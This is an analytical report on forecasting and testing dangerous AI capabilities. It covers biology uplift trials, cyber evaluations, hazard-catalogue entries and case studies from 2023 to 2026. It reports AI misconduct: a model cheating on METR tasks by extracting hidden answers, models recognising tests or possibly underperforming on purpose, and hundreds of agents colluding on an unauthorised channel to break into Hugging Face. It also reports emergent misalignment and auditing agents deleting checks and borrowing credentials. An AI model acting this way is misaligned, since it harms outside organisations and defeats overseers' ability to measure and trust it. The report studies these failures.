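By 2025 a model could outscore most virologists on a written test, but models helped novices in the laboratory less than experts expected. Catalogues list capabilities because they could lead to harm, so developers need more than forecasts of test scores.

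Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to forecast the rest. They start from the "uplift ratio",

*U* = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it.

A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If nobody can do the task unaided, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and her co-authors treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability.

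Measuring *U* requires a trial with human volunteers, which can take months. They therefore suggest running trials on a few models and fitting an equation that predicts *U* from those models' scores on public benchmarks, *B*₁ to *B*ₙ:

*U* ≈ β₀ + β₁*B*₁ + β₂*B*₂ + … + βₙ*B*ₙ.

For each new model, a developer would put its benchmark scores into the equation and run another trial if the predicted uplift passed a set limit. Suppose three models scored 40, 50 and 60 on a biology exam and gave uplifts of 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0. Each extra point corresponds to 0.03 of uplift, so the predicted uplift for a model that scored 80 would be about 2.6. If the limit were 2.5, the developer would run the trial. The best predictors would differ between hazards, with coding tests probably more useful for cyberattacks and biology exams for pathogens.

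The idea is sensible, but there is hardly any data to fit. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine experiments with people on harmful tasks. Only five, all in biology, have a published ratio, and the ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5. There is some sign of the pattern the equation needs. In a test of reconstructing a virus, the ratio was 1.32 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5. But the measurements are noisy. In Anthropic's report on Sonnet 3.7, the ratio for planning how to acquire a biological weapon was 2.1. In the company's next report, the ratio for the same model was 1.5 on what seems to be a similar task, and the difference from unaided people was no longer statistically significant. That error is as large as the gap between one generation of models and the next.

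The ratio also leaves out the starting level. A model that raises success from 1% to 3% has the same uplift as one that raises it from 30% to 90%, though far more attackers would succeed with the second. The 7% success rate of novices who attempted the core laboratory tasks without AI is therefore as important to a forecast as the uplift.

Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they have to use a safe substitute, such as producing a harmless protein, and show that people who get more help on the substitute would also get more help on the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking this on pairs of similar tasks, and in their worked example the minimum acceptable correlation is 0.25. At that correlation, one task explains only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25 squared), so a developer could predict little about the real task from a substitute that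 only just met the minimum.

The results in biology are less puzzling when each study is matched to a step on the way to harm. The virology test measures whether a model can diagnose a problem on paper. Planning the work is a later step. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, with AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with only the internet. Active Site's volunteers had to carry out the work by hand. A forecaster could predict the first of these steps years too late and the last too early, and a single date for "biological weapons" would hide both errors.

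In cybersecurity, fewer obstacles stand between a high test score and real harm, because a model that can write an attack can usually also run it, but some remain. AISI's simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, and the model started with a foothold inside. AISI says its results don't show how models would do against real systems with defences. METR has similarly found that agents do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones that a computer can score. Forecasting when attacks will succeed requires separate estimates for these obstacles, some of which defenders are changing as models improve.

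### Whether a general index can warn of unlisted hazards

All these forecasts start from a named hazard. The finding that a single number accounts for nearly 80% of the differences between models suggests that forecasts may not need one. When that number rises, untested abilities are probably improving too. OpenAI's November proposal for limits on overall capability depends on a similar assumption.

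The remaining 20% still leaves room for sizeable errors. If models' scores on a typical benchmark differ from the average by about 15 points, predictions based only on each model's general ability would still be off by about 15 × √0.2, or nearly 7 points. This estimate applies to benchmarks like the eight that Ruan and his co-authors chose, which cover common skills such as everyday reasoning, school maths and programming. An ability such as recognising an anonymous writer from a draft might follow general ability much less closely.

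The index also does not measure danger. As with the methods in the previous section, forecasting a hazard from a rise in the index requires a test of that hazard and several models' scores on it.

A general index could, however, help a developer decide when to repeat an open-ended search. The developer could search each time the index had risen by, say, 5 points, instead of every six months. That would mean two searches a year if models gained 10 points a year, and four if the rate doubled, without anyone having to notice the acceleration and change the schedule. The developer would need a separate rule for specialised training, which may hardly change the index.

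## Whether tests show what a model can do

Much of the case for hazard catalogues rests on the claim that people can measure AI models. Developers can test a model before they release it, whereas a new virus may already be spreading when virologists first find it. The forecasts in the previous section also started from test scores. But a score is useful only if it is close to what the model can do, and it can be too high or too low.

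Suppose a developer thinks it as likely as not that a new model can break into a certain kind of server. Testers try to get the model to do it, and it fails. If their test would reveal the ability 95% of the time when the model has it, the chance that the model has it falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 5%.

If the test would reveal the ability only 60% of the time, the chance falls to 29%, which is still a serious risk if the server belongs to a hospital. Developers rarely know a test's detection rate, because it depends on elicitation and they can't be sure how much more ability further effort would have revealed.

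### How much testers can leave out

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure the effect of elicitation. They surveyed techniques that improve a finished model and asked how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without it would need compute *C*′ to reach the same score, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

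Toolformer was a small model that its developers had taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore improved the model more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (ordinary use = 1) |
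| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning a model to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Having copies of a model divide up a task and learn from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
| Generating 100 answers and having a second model pick the best | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 |

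Most of the techniques produced a gain above 5. Davidson and his co-authors took the scores from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains are also narrower than those from extra training. One kind of fine-tuning produced a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language tests.

The survey is now mostly of historical interest, since reasoning models work step by step without being prompted to. Newer studies measure the effect of letting models work longer. Testers usually cap the tokens a model can use on each task to control costs, but AISI and the security company Irregular raised the cap on their hacking tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at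 the higher cap cost around $10, so anyone who wanted those abilities could have afforded them.

Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published that July. That is nearly three doublings, which would take about 13 months at the rate AISI had estimated in February, one doubling every 4.7 months. A tester who used the lower cap would therefore have underestimated the best models by about a year of progress.

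A fixed token cap also distorts the trend. Longer tasks need more tokens, so the cap cuts off the hardest tasks first, and newer models gain more from a higher cap than older ones. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the lower cap gave a doubling time of 4 months, a 60% steeper trend would mean a doubling time of 2.5 months. A developer that scheduled its safeguards using the 4-month figure would finish many of them late.

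More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench challenges it failed, yet a much larger budget hardly raised its success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench with a test in which agents investigate attacks through security logs. Spending more raised scores on Cybench, but in the log test the extra money often went to more searches after the agents had missed the important clue. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it gets in. If so, a small budget is more likely to make a cyber evaluation misleading than a biology exam.

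Testers can judge how far to trust a failure by raising the computing budget in steps and plotting the score. If the score is still rising when they stop, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it levels off, they have better evidence of a real limit, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also flatten the curve. This check covers only the computing budget, and a model with the wrong tools may level off at a low score however long it works.

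### Abilities gained after the tests

Even excellent testers can use only the techniques that exist when they run the test. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They quote an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, of which 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. Few organisations can train such a model, but many can afford to improve one that they can fine-tune. Someone might also extend a model in a way its developer never considered, such as by connecting it to robotic equipment that makes chemicals.

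A model can also become more dangerous when computing gets cheaper, even if nobody changes the model or invents anything. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, an attack that takes a billion tokens would cost about $200, twenty times as much as one of AISI's 50-million-token runs. An attack that takes a hundred billion tokens would cost about $20,000, which would put off many criminals until prices fell. Testers have to spend far more than an attacker, because an attacker needs only one success, while testers need a reliable estimate of the success rate on many tasks. Running a hundred tasks ten times each, at a billion tokens and $200 a run, would cost $200,000. A large developer could easily pay that, but a small non-profit might not be able to.

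Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers add safeguards at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous. The hypothetical cyber alarm earlier in this report included a 10-task buffer for users' better tools. Measurements could replace that guess, but the right buffer changes over time. Some techniques work only on large enough models, and newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a buffer based on last year's model will probably be too small. Researchers also didn't know how much several techniques would add when combined.

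### Behaviour too rare for a test to catch

Some behaviour is so rare that testers are unlikely to see it, however well they run the test. A model that has learned to refuse requests for weapons instructions might still answer one in 100,000, and a widely used model receives a huge number of requests.

Suppose testers send 10,000 queries and the model never misbehaves. If it misbehaves with probability *p* on each query, the chance of seeing nothing is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The largest *p* that would still give a clean test 5% of the time comes from

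(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/10,000.

If *n* test queries produce no event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 10,000 test queries, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which would allow about 3,000 events over 10 million real queries. The true number could be zero, but the test can't show that. Testers would need 30 million queries without an event to lower the bound to one in 10 million. Even then, the bound would hold only if the test queries resembled the real ones.

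In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces an unwanted behaviour. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a query that was refused in the test might still produce the behaviour once in a million attempts. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, researchers can calculate its probability directly from the probabilities the model gives to each token, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

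The forecast depends on the riskiest queries, and has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of record floods and other extremes, implies that under fairly general conditions the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score ψ falls roughly in a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*. Fit *a*, which is negative, and *b*.
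4. To find the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, set ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*. This gives ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. Convert it back to a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Some invented numbers show how quickly the danger can grow. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table, and the line through them gives the other two:

| Number of queries | Typical elicitation probability of the riskiest one |
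| --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

Suppose the most effective of 1,000 queries has a probability *p* of one in 10,000 of eliciting a dangerous response, and each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves −ln *p*. A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the most effective of 10,000 queries would work about one time in 100. Among 100,000 users, one would probably find a query that worked about one time in ten.

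Jones and colleagues tested the method on versions of Anthropic's Claude, using requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their combinations of test and deployment size, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 100 could mean anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. But the method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

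Harm can also become likely across many queries even if each one carries little risk. If 100,000 people each send a query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%.

The method has two gaps that matter for novel hazards. Jones and colleagues assumed that real queries would resemble the test queries, but attackers try a different approach when one fails, and users find new things to do with a model. They also had to specify a behaviour before they could measure its probability, so the method can show that a listed behaviour will appear at scale but cannot forecast one that nobody has described.

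### When the test stops working

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how badly a measurement can break down. METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, but the model often cheated, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbade. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended on what METR did with those attempts. METR (2026) gives three estimates:

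| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Each treatment has a drawback. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the second range runs to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

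METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, from other OpenAI test scores and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. This was a reasonable way to judge an ordinary new model. But a long-term trend can't reveal a model that has suddenly departed from it, which is the kind of model it is most important for a catalogue's tests to catch. The cheating was also informative, because a model that finds a hidden answer has shown some of the skill an intruder needs, whatever its score.

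Models are also getting better at recognising tests. In its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI explains that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, made-up data and obstacles that look deliberate, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. This can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports that all six models studied did worse on safety tests than in comparable real use. Their results changed significantly when they were told what a test was measuring, but not when they were told that they were in a test.

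These results concern propensities, and a model that behaves oddly in tests of those may still try its hardest in a test of its chemistry knowledge. The worry about capability tests is that a model could recognise one and deliberately do badly on it. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks this is possible, and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

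### When a test overstates the danger

So far the errors have mostly understated what models can do, but a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's o3, which had outscored most virologists on a written test, was one of the models Active Site gave to novices in its laboratory trial in summer 2025.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks, in order, were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't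 know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 novices with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models had outscored virologists on written tests, but they made no visible difference to how many novices finished.

The trial can't show that the models were useless, though, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling results from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without them. A modest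 benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large benefit for novices using these models is unlikely.

The participants' records help explain the gap between the exam and the laboratory. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not know enough to notice. Of the participants with models, 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. The written test may have measured the models' knowledge accurately, but it poorly predicted how much of that knowledge a beginner could use.

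The result will also date quickly. All the models were from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available to participants only partway through. Developers have since released several generations, and specialised biology tools now make fewer errors with DNA sequences. However, the trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to find materials. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They didn't test experienced biologists, who could spot a model's mistakes and might gain much more.

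A developer that used the written virology test to decide when to add safeguards would have added them before the risk from novices required it, and would probably have blocked some legitimate research. That is a real loss, but the developer could relax the safeguards when better evidence arrived. If it instead overlooked a model's abilities and released the weights, it could not undo the release.

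### What more access would change

Outside evaluators could catch some of these errors, but they often have little time and limited access to the model. Apollo and AISI, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) considers what would improve if developers gave evaluators more access to the model, more information about it and more time.

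With "black-box" access, evaluators can only send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds some internal data, such as the probability of each token. Without those probabilities, evaluators using Jones and colleagues' method have to sample each query hundreds of times. With full "white-box" access, evaluators can also fine-tune the model and examine its internal activity, which helps them find abilities that prompts don't bring out.

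More information and time would help evaluators avoid both underestimating and overestimating what a model can do. If they know which tools and token limits a developer used, they can tell whether a poor result is due to the model or to the way it was tested. With several weeks instead of a few days, they can also repeat a surprising result, which makes them less likely to overstate a danger.

An evaluator with more access could leak trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards, and supervising visitors takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms. They suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability and white-box access for step changes. But the developer would have to choose the level of access before the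 evaluation, which is supposed to measure the size of the jump. A developer that underestimates its model, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in, would give evaluators too little access to correct the mistake. A safer rule would base access on something the developer knows before testing, such as how much compute it used or whether it changed its training method.

OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators give them more access than most earlier arrangements did, though the agreements mostly concern misbehaviour and safeguards rather than capabilities. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, evaluators can get access to saved versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. One evaluator, Apollo, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove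 confidential information from its reports, but can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz objects that this is still less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Greater access to a model can't fix every problem with a test. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual guardrails, which is more than many evaluators get. It still couldn't produce a reliable time horizon, which would require longer tasks that a model can't cheat on.

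## What the catalogues foresaw, mistimed and missed from 2023 to 2026

Developers and researchers have been publishing hazard catalogues since 2023, so there are now more than three years of events to check the entries against. The checks below use the measures from the first section (coverage, resolution and lead time) and the four kinds of miss. An entry counts only if it was published before the event. Who published it also matters, because a hazard on an academic list can warn people, but only an entry in a developer's own rules can oblige that developer to hold back a model.

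### Claude Mythos Preview

No hazard was covered better than cyber-offence. Shevlane and colleagues listed it in May 2023. By February 2026, every member company of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had a safety framework that named advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The forum added that setting and testing thresholds for these threats can be difficult.

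On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it generally, largely because of its hacking ability. The company gave access to organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair flaws before models with the same ability became common.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look for a serious flaw overnight and found a complete, working attack in the morning. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced a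 working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working attacks when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos describes a formal version of the Firefox test, which left out some of the browser's main defences. Almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 successes shouldn't be read as 181 different ways into a browser. Mythos still beat the older models after Anthropic removed those two flaws, so its lead didn't depend on them.

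The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* offers a check from outside the company. The institute had built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A tester who counted only completed attacks would have seen a jump from zero to 30% and missed that the previous model could already get halfway. The simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

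Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure skill at exploiting a known flaw, and Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than in an average period of 2025, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use to people looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

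The catalogues listed the hazard, but no developer's entry gave a year, so none was strictly wrong about the timing. Epoch's 7 months is the best available measure of how early the ability came. Public tests had also fallen behind. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say that no public benchmark for writing attacks was hard enough to measure Mythos when Anthropic announced it. A benchmark released in the following weeks contains 898 real flaws. Mythos exploited the intended flaw within two hours in 157 cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15.

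### Whether a threshold held Mythos back

A reader might assume that Mythos had crossed a cyber threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had no such threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research. It put cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities that needed investigation. That entry covered models that could greatly enhance or automate destructive attacks, for instance by "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains", and said Anthropic would consider releasing such models in phases. This is close to what happened eleven months later.

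Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect five days before the announcement, no longer included the entry. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, opportunities for a model to commit high-stakes sabotage, and automated research. Anthropic describes the policy as "not designed to be comprehensive". According to a footnote in the system card, the decision to withhold Mythos "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

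Cyber-offence was on another of the company's lists, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic had published to comply with California's SB 53. That framework sorts models into tiers of capability. The footnote doesn't mention it, but the system card says that Anthropic "elected" to restrict access, which suggests that its leaders decided to do so without being required to.

People disagree about whether this counts as a failure. In the forum discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one participant takes the footnote to mean that the policy failed to stop a dangerous release. Another replies that Anthropic may have seen a specific danger outside the policy's scope and dealt with it separately. The reply is fair to Anthropic, which did act, but a company with more impatient leaders could have put Mythos on general sale without violating the same policy.

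The earlier entry may still have helped. It committed Anthropic to consulting cyber experts and testing for these skills, so when the ability arrived, the company had people who could recognise it. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed legislation that would require developers to test for four categories of risk, including offensive cyber operations (Anthropic, 2026).

### Where the skill came from

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos to hack, and that its hacking skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Much of the understanding needed to exploit a flaw in a program is also needed to repair it.

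A plausible rival explanation is that Anthropic had started using reinforcement learning on hacking exercises. Hacking suits this method unusually well because a computer can check whether an attack worked, and there is an almost unlimited supply of software to practise on. The gains were largest in hacking and substantial in programming, as one would expect if the company had concentrated its training there. But this explanation is a guess from the pattern of results, and it contradicts the developers' account.

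Some of the evidence favours Anthropic's account. The company's index of its models' general ability rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos as before, depending on when the company judged the speed-up to have begun, so something broader than hacking had clearly improved. But a company can improve a model generally while also training it hard on related skills, and a model "not explicitly trained" to hack may still have had a lot of practice at finding and repairing bugs. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing what was in the training.

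Who could have foreseen Mythos's hacking ability depends on how the model acquired it. If Anthropic trained it to hack, the staff knew months ahead and could have written a dated catalogue entry. If the ability came from the model getting better at programming, even the staff could have been surprised, and catalogue writers would need to track the harmless skills related to each dangerous one.

### GPT-6 Astra

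OpenAI's list worked more as its designers intended. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. On 1 September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, under the wording it had published in April 2025. Two days later it began giving Astra to a limited group of organisations. Because of the rating, the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

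The entry had a lead time of more than sixteen months and good resolution, since it specified the targets, the skill and the absence of human help. But it gave no date, so a reader in April 2025 could not tell whether to expect the capability in 2026 or 2030. The two levels were also only seven months apart, so a developer testing every four months would have had a single round of tests between them.

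Even this wording leaves room for dispute. In April Mythos did something very like what OpenAI's Critical level describes, but outside testers told Anthropic that an early version had failed to find any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Assessors could disagree about whether a model first reached OpenAI's threshold in April or September 2026, depending on how they read "many" and "hardened" in OpenAI's definition.

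METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, contains a more measurable entry. It places a model in a dangerous cyber tier once the model succeeds half the time on hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours. Mythos completed every AISI task of that length within about nine months of the template's publication. Anyone could have used this threshold to decide whether a model belonged in the tier, but the template was only a non-binding example for developers to adapt.

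### Persuasion

Developers can also remove hazards from a catalogue, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Shevlane and colleagues listed persuasion and manipulation in 2023, and OpenAI's first framework graded models on persuasion from low to critical. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, explaining that the framework was for severe harms that met its new criteria. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

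Anthropic had also left persuasion out of its commitments. It acknowledged the potential risk in a footnote but thought the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include.

Fourteen months after OpenAI's change, Hackenburg and colleagues published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026). In this preprint from AISI and Oxford, AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

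The study doesn't refute OpenAI's reasons. Raising donations is far less serious than killing thousands of people, and if a persuasive model started to distort public life, there might be time to notice and respond. OpenAI could fairly say that models had gained the ability without causing a catastrophe. But because the company had removed the category, it had no threshold to compare the result with. Nobody had to decide whether a model that beats professionals needs stronger safeguards, or explain why it doesn't.

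Other lists still included manipulation. The EU's Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation, which METR's template describes as distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The template has its eight-hour test for cyber-offence, but for manipulation it has only a note that developers should define a measurable level. Karnofsky's tripwire from December 2024, a great increase in the effect of professional persuasion per dollar, is easier to check. If a model raised three times as much per conversation as a canvasser, and each conversation cost a tenth as much, persuasion per dollar would be thirty times higher. The threefold result alone might not seem like a great increase, so anyone using this tripwire would have to measure costs too.

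### Agents acting together

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began during a test of hacking ability. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was aimed mainly at learning how the test scored the agents, and less at stealing the answers. It lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

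Several lists covered part of this. Entries on cyber-offence covered the break-in. METR's template, published eleven months earlier, comes closest to the rest. Its long list of things for developers to consider includes whether a model tends towards "colluding or conflicting with other AI systems" and how it might interact with them, but this is a single phrase with no threshold or test. No entry described hundreds of agents organising themselves on a channel that their developer didn't know about.

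The harm also came before release, so a list that only controls releases couldn't have prevented it. Some developers had allowed for harm at this stage. In its risk report on Mythos, Anthropic considers a model that uses its access within an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. The company also held a 24-hour alignment review, its first such review, before letting staff use an early version of Mythos widely in February 2026. But Anthropic's threat model concerns damage to the organisation using the model, and the Hugging Face agents damaged a different organisation.

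Testing one copy of a model at a time can easily miss such behaviour. As an invented example, suppose an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proposing an attack. A tester who ran ten copies would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Among 1,200 copies, the chance that at least one proposes an attack is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. If the agents share a message board, that one proposal can reach all the other agents. A developer who plans to run a thousand agents together therefore has to test them together, in an environment where they can't reach anyone else.

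### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which it answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't tell the user. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, giving harmful advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. About a fifth of its answers to a chosen set of questions were misaligned. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a security class, so the code alone didn't explain it.

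The researchers hadn't expected this, and no hazard catalogue had an entry for it. Shevlane and colleagues had called for tests of whether models tend to cause harm, and a defender of the catalogues could stretch that general category to cover the finding. But the category wouldn't have led anyone to check a model's views on human freedom after fine-tuning it on bad code.

A longer list of capabilities would not have helped, because GPT-4o could already write hostile sentences. Fine-tuning after release made it more likely to write them, and tests of the original model could not have revealed that change. A developer could respond by repeating a broad set of behaviour tests on fine-tuned versions, including versions whose training data look unrelated to the behaviours being tested. The developer wouldn't need to predict which narrow training produces which strange result.

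By December 2026, OpenAI's auditing agents had found misbehaviour such as borrowing credentials and deleting checks. This was also a matter of propensity, but it fitted headings the company already had.

### Listed hazards that have not fully arrived

A fair score has to include warnings that have not come true, most clearly those about novel biological weapons. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already had a threshold for models that would substantially help a state weapons programme, such as by designing new weapons. The later threshold covers models that significantly help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19.

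Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short. In its trials, neither people using the model nor the model working as an agent produced a catastrophic plan without critical flaws, although experts could consistently produce largely feasible ones. But Mythos was also the first model to nearly match leading specialists at designing biological sequences for a given function, which was a warning sign. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace rare experts. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices using mid-2025 models had shown little benefit.

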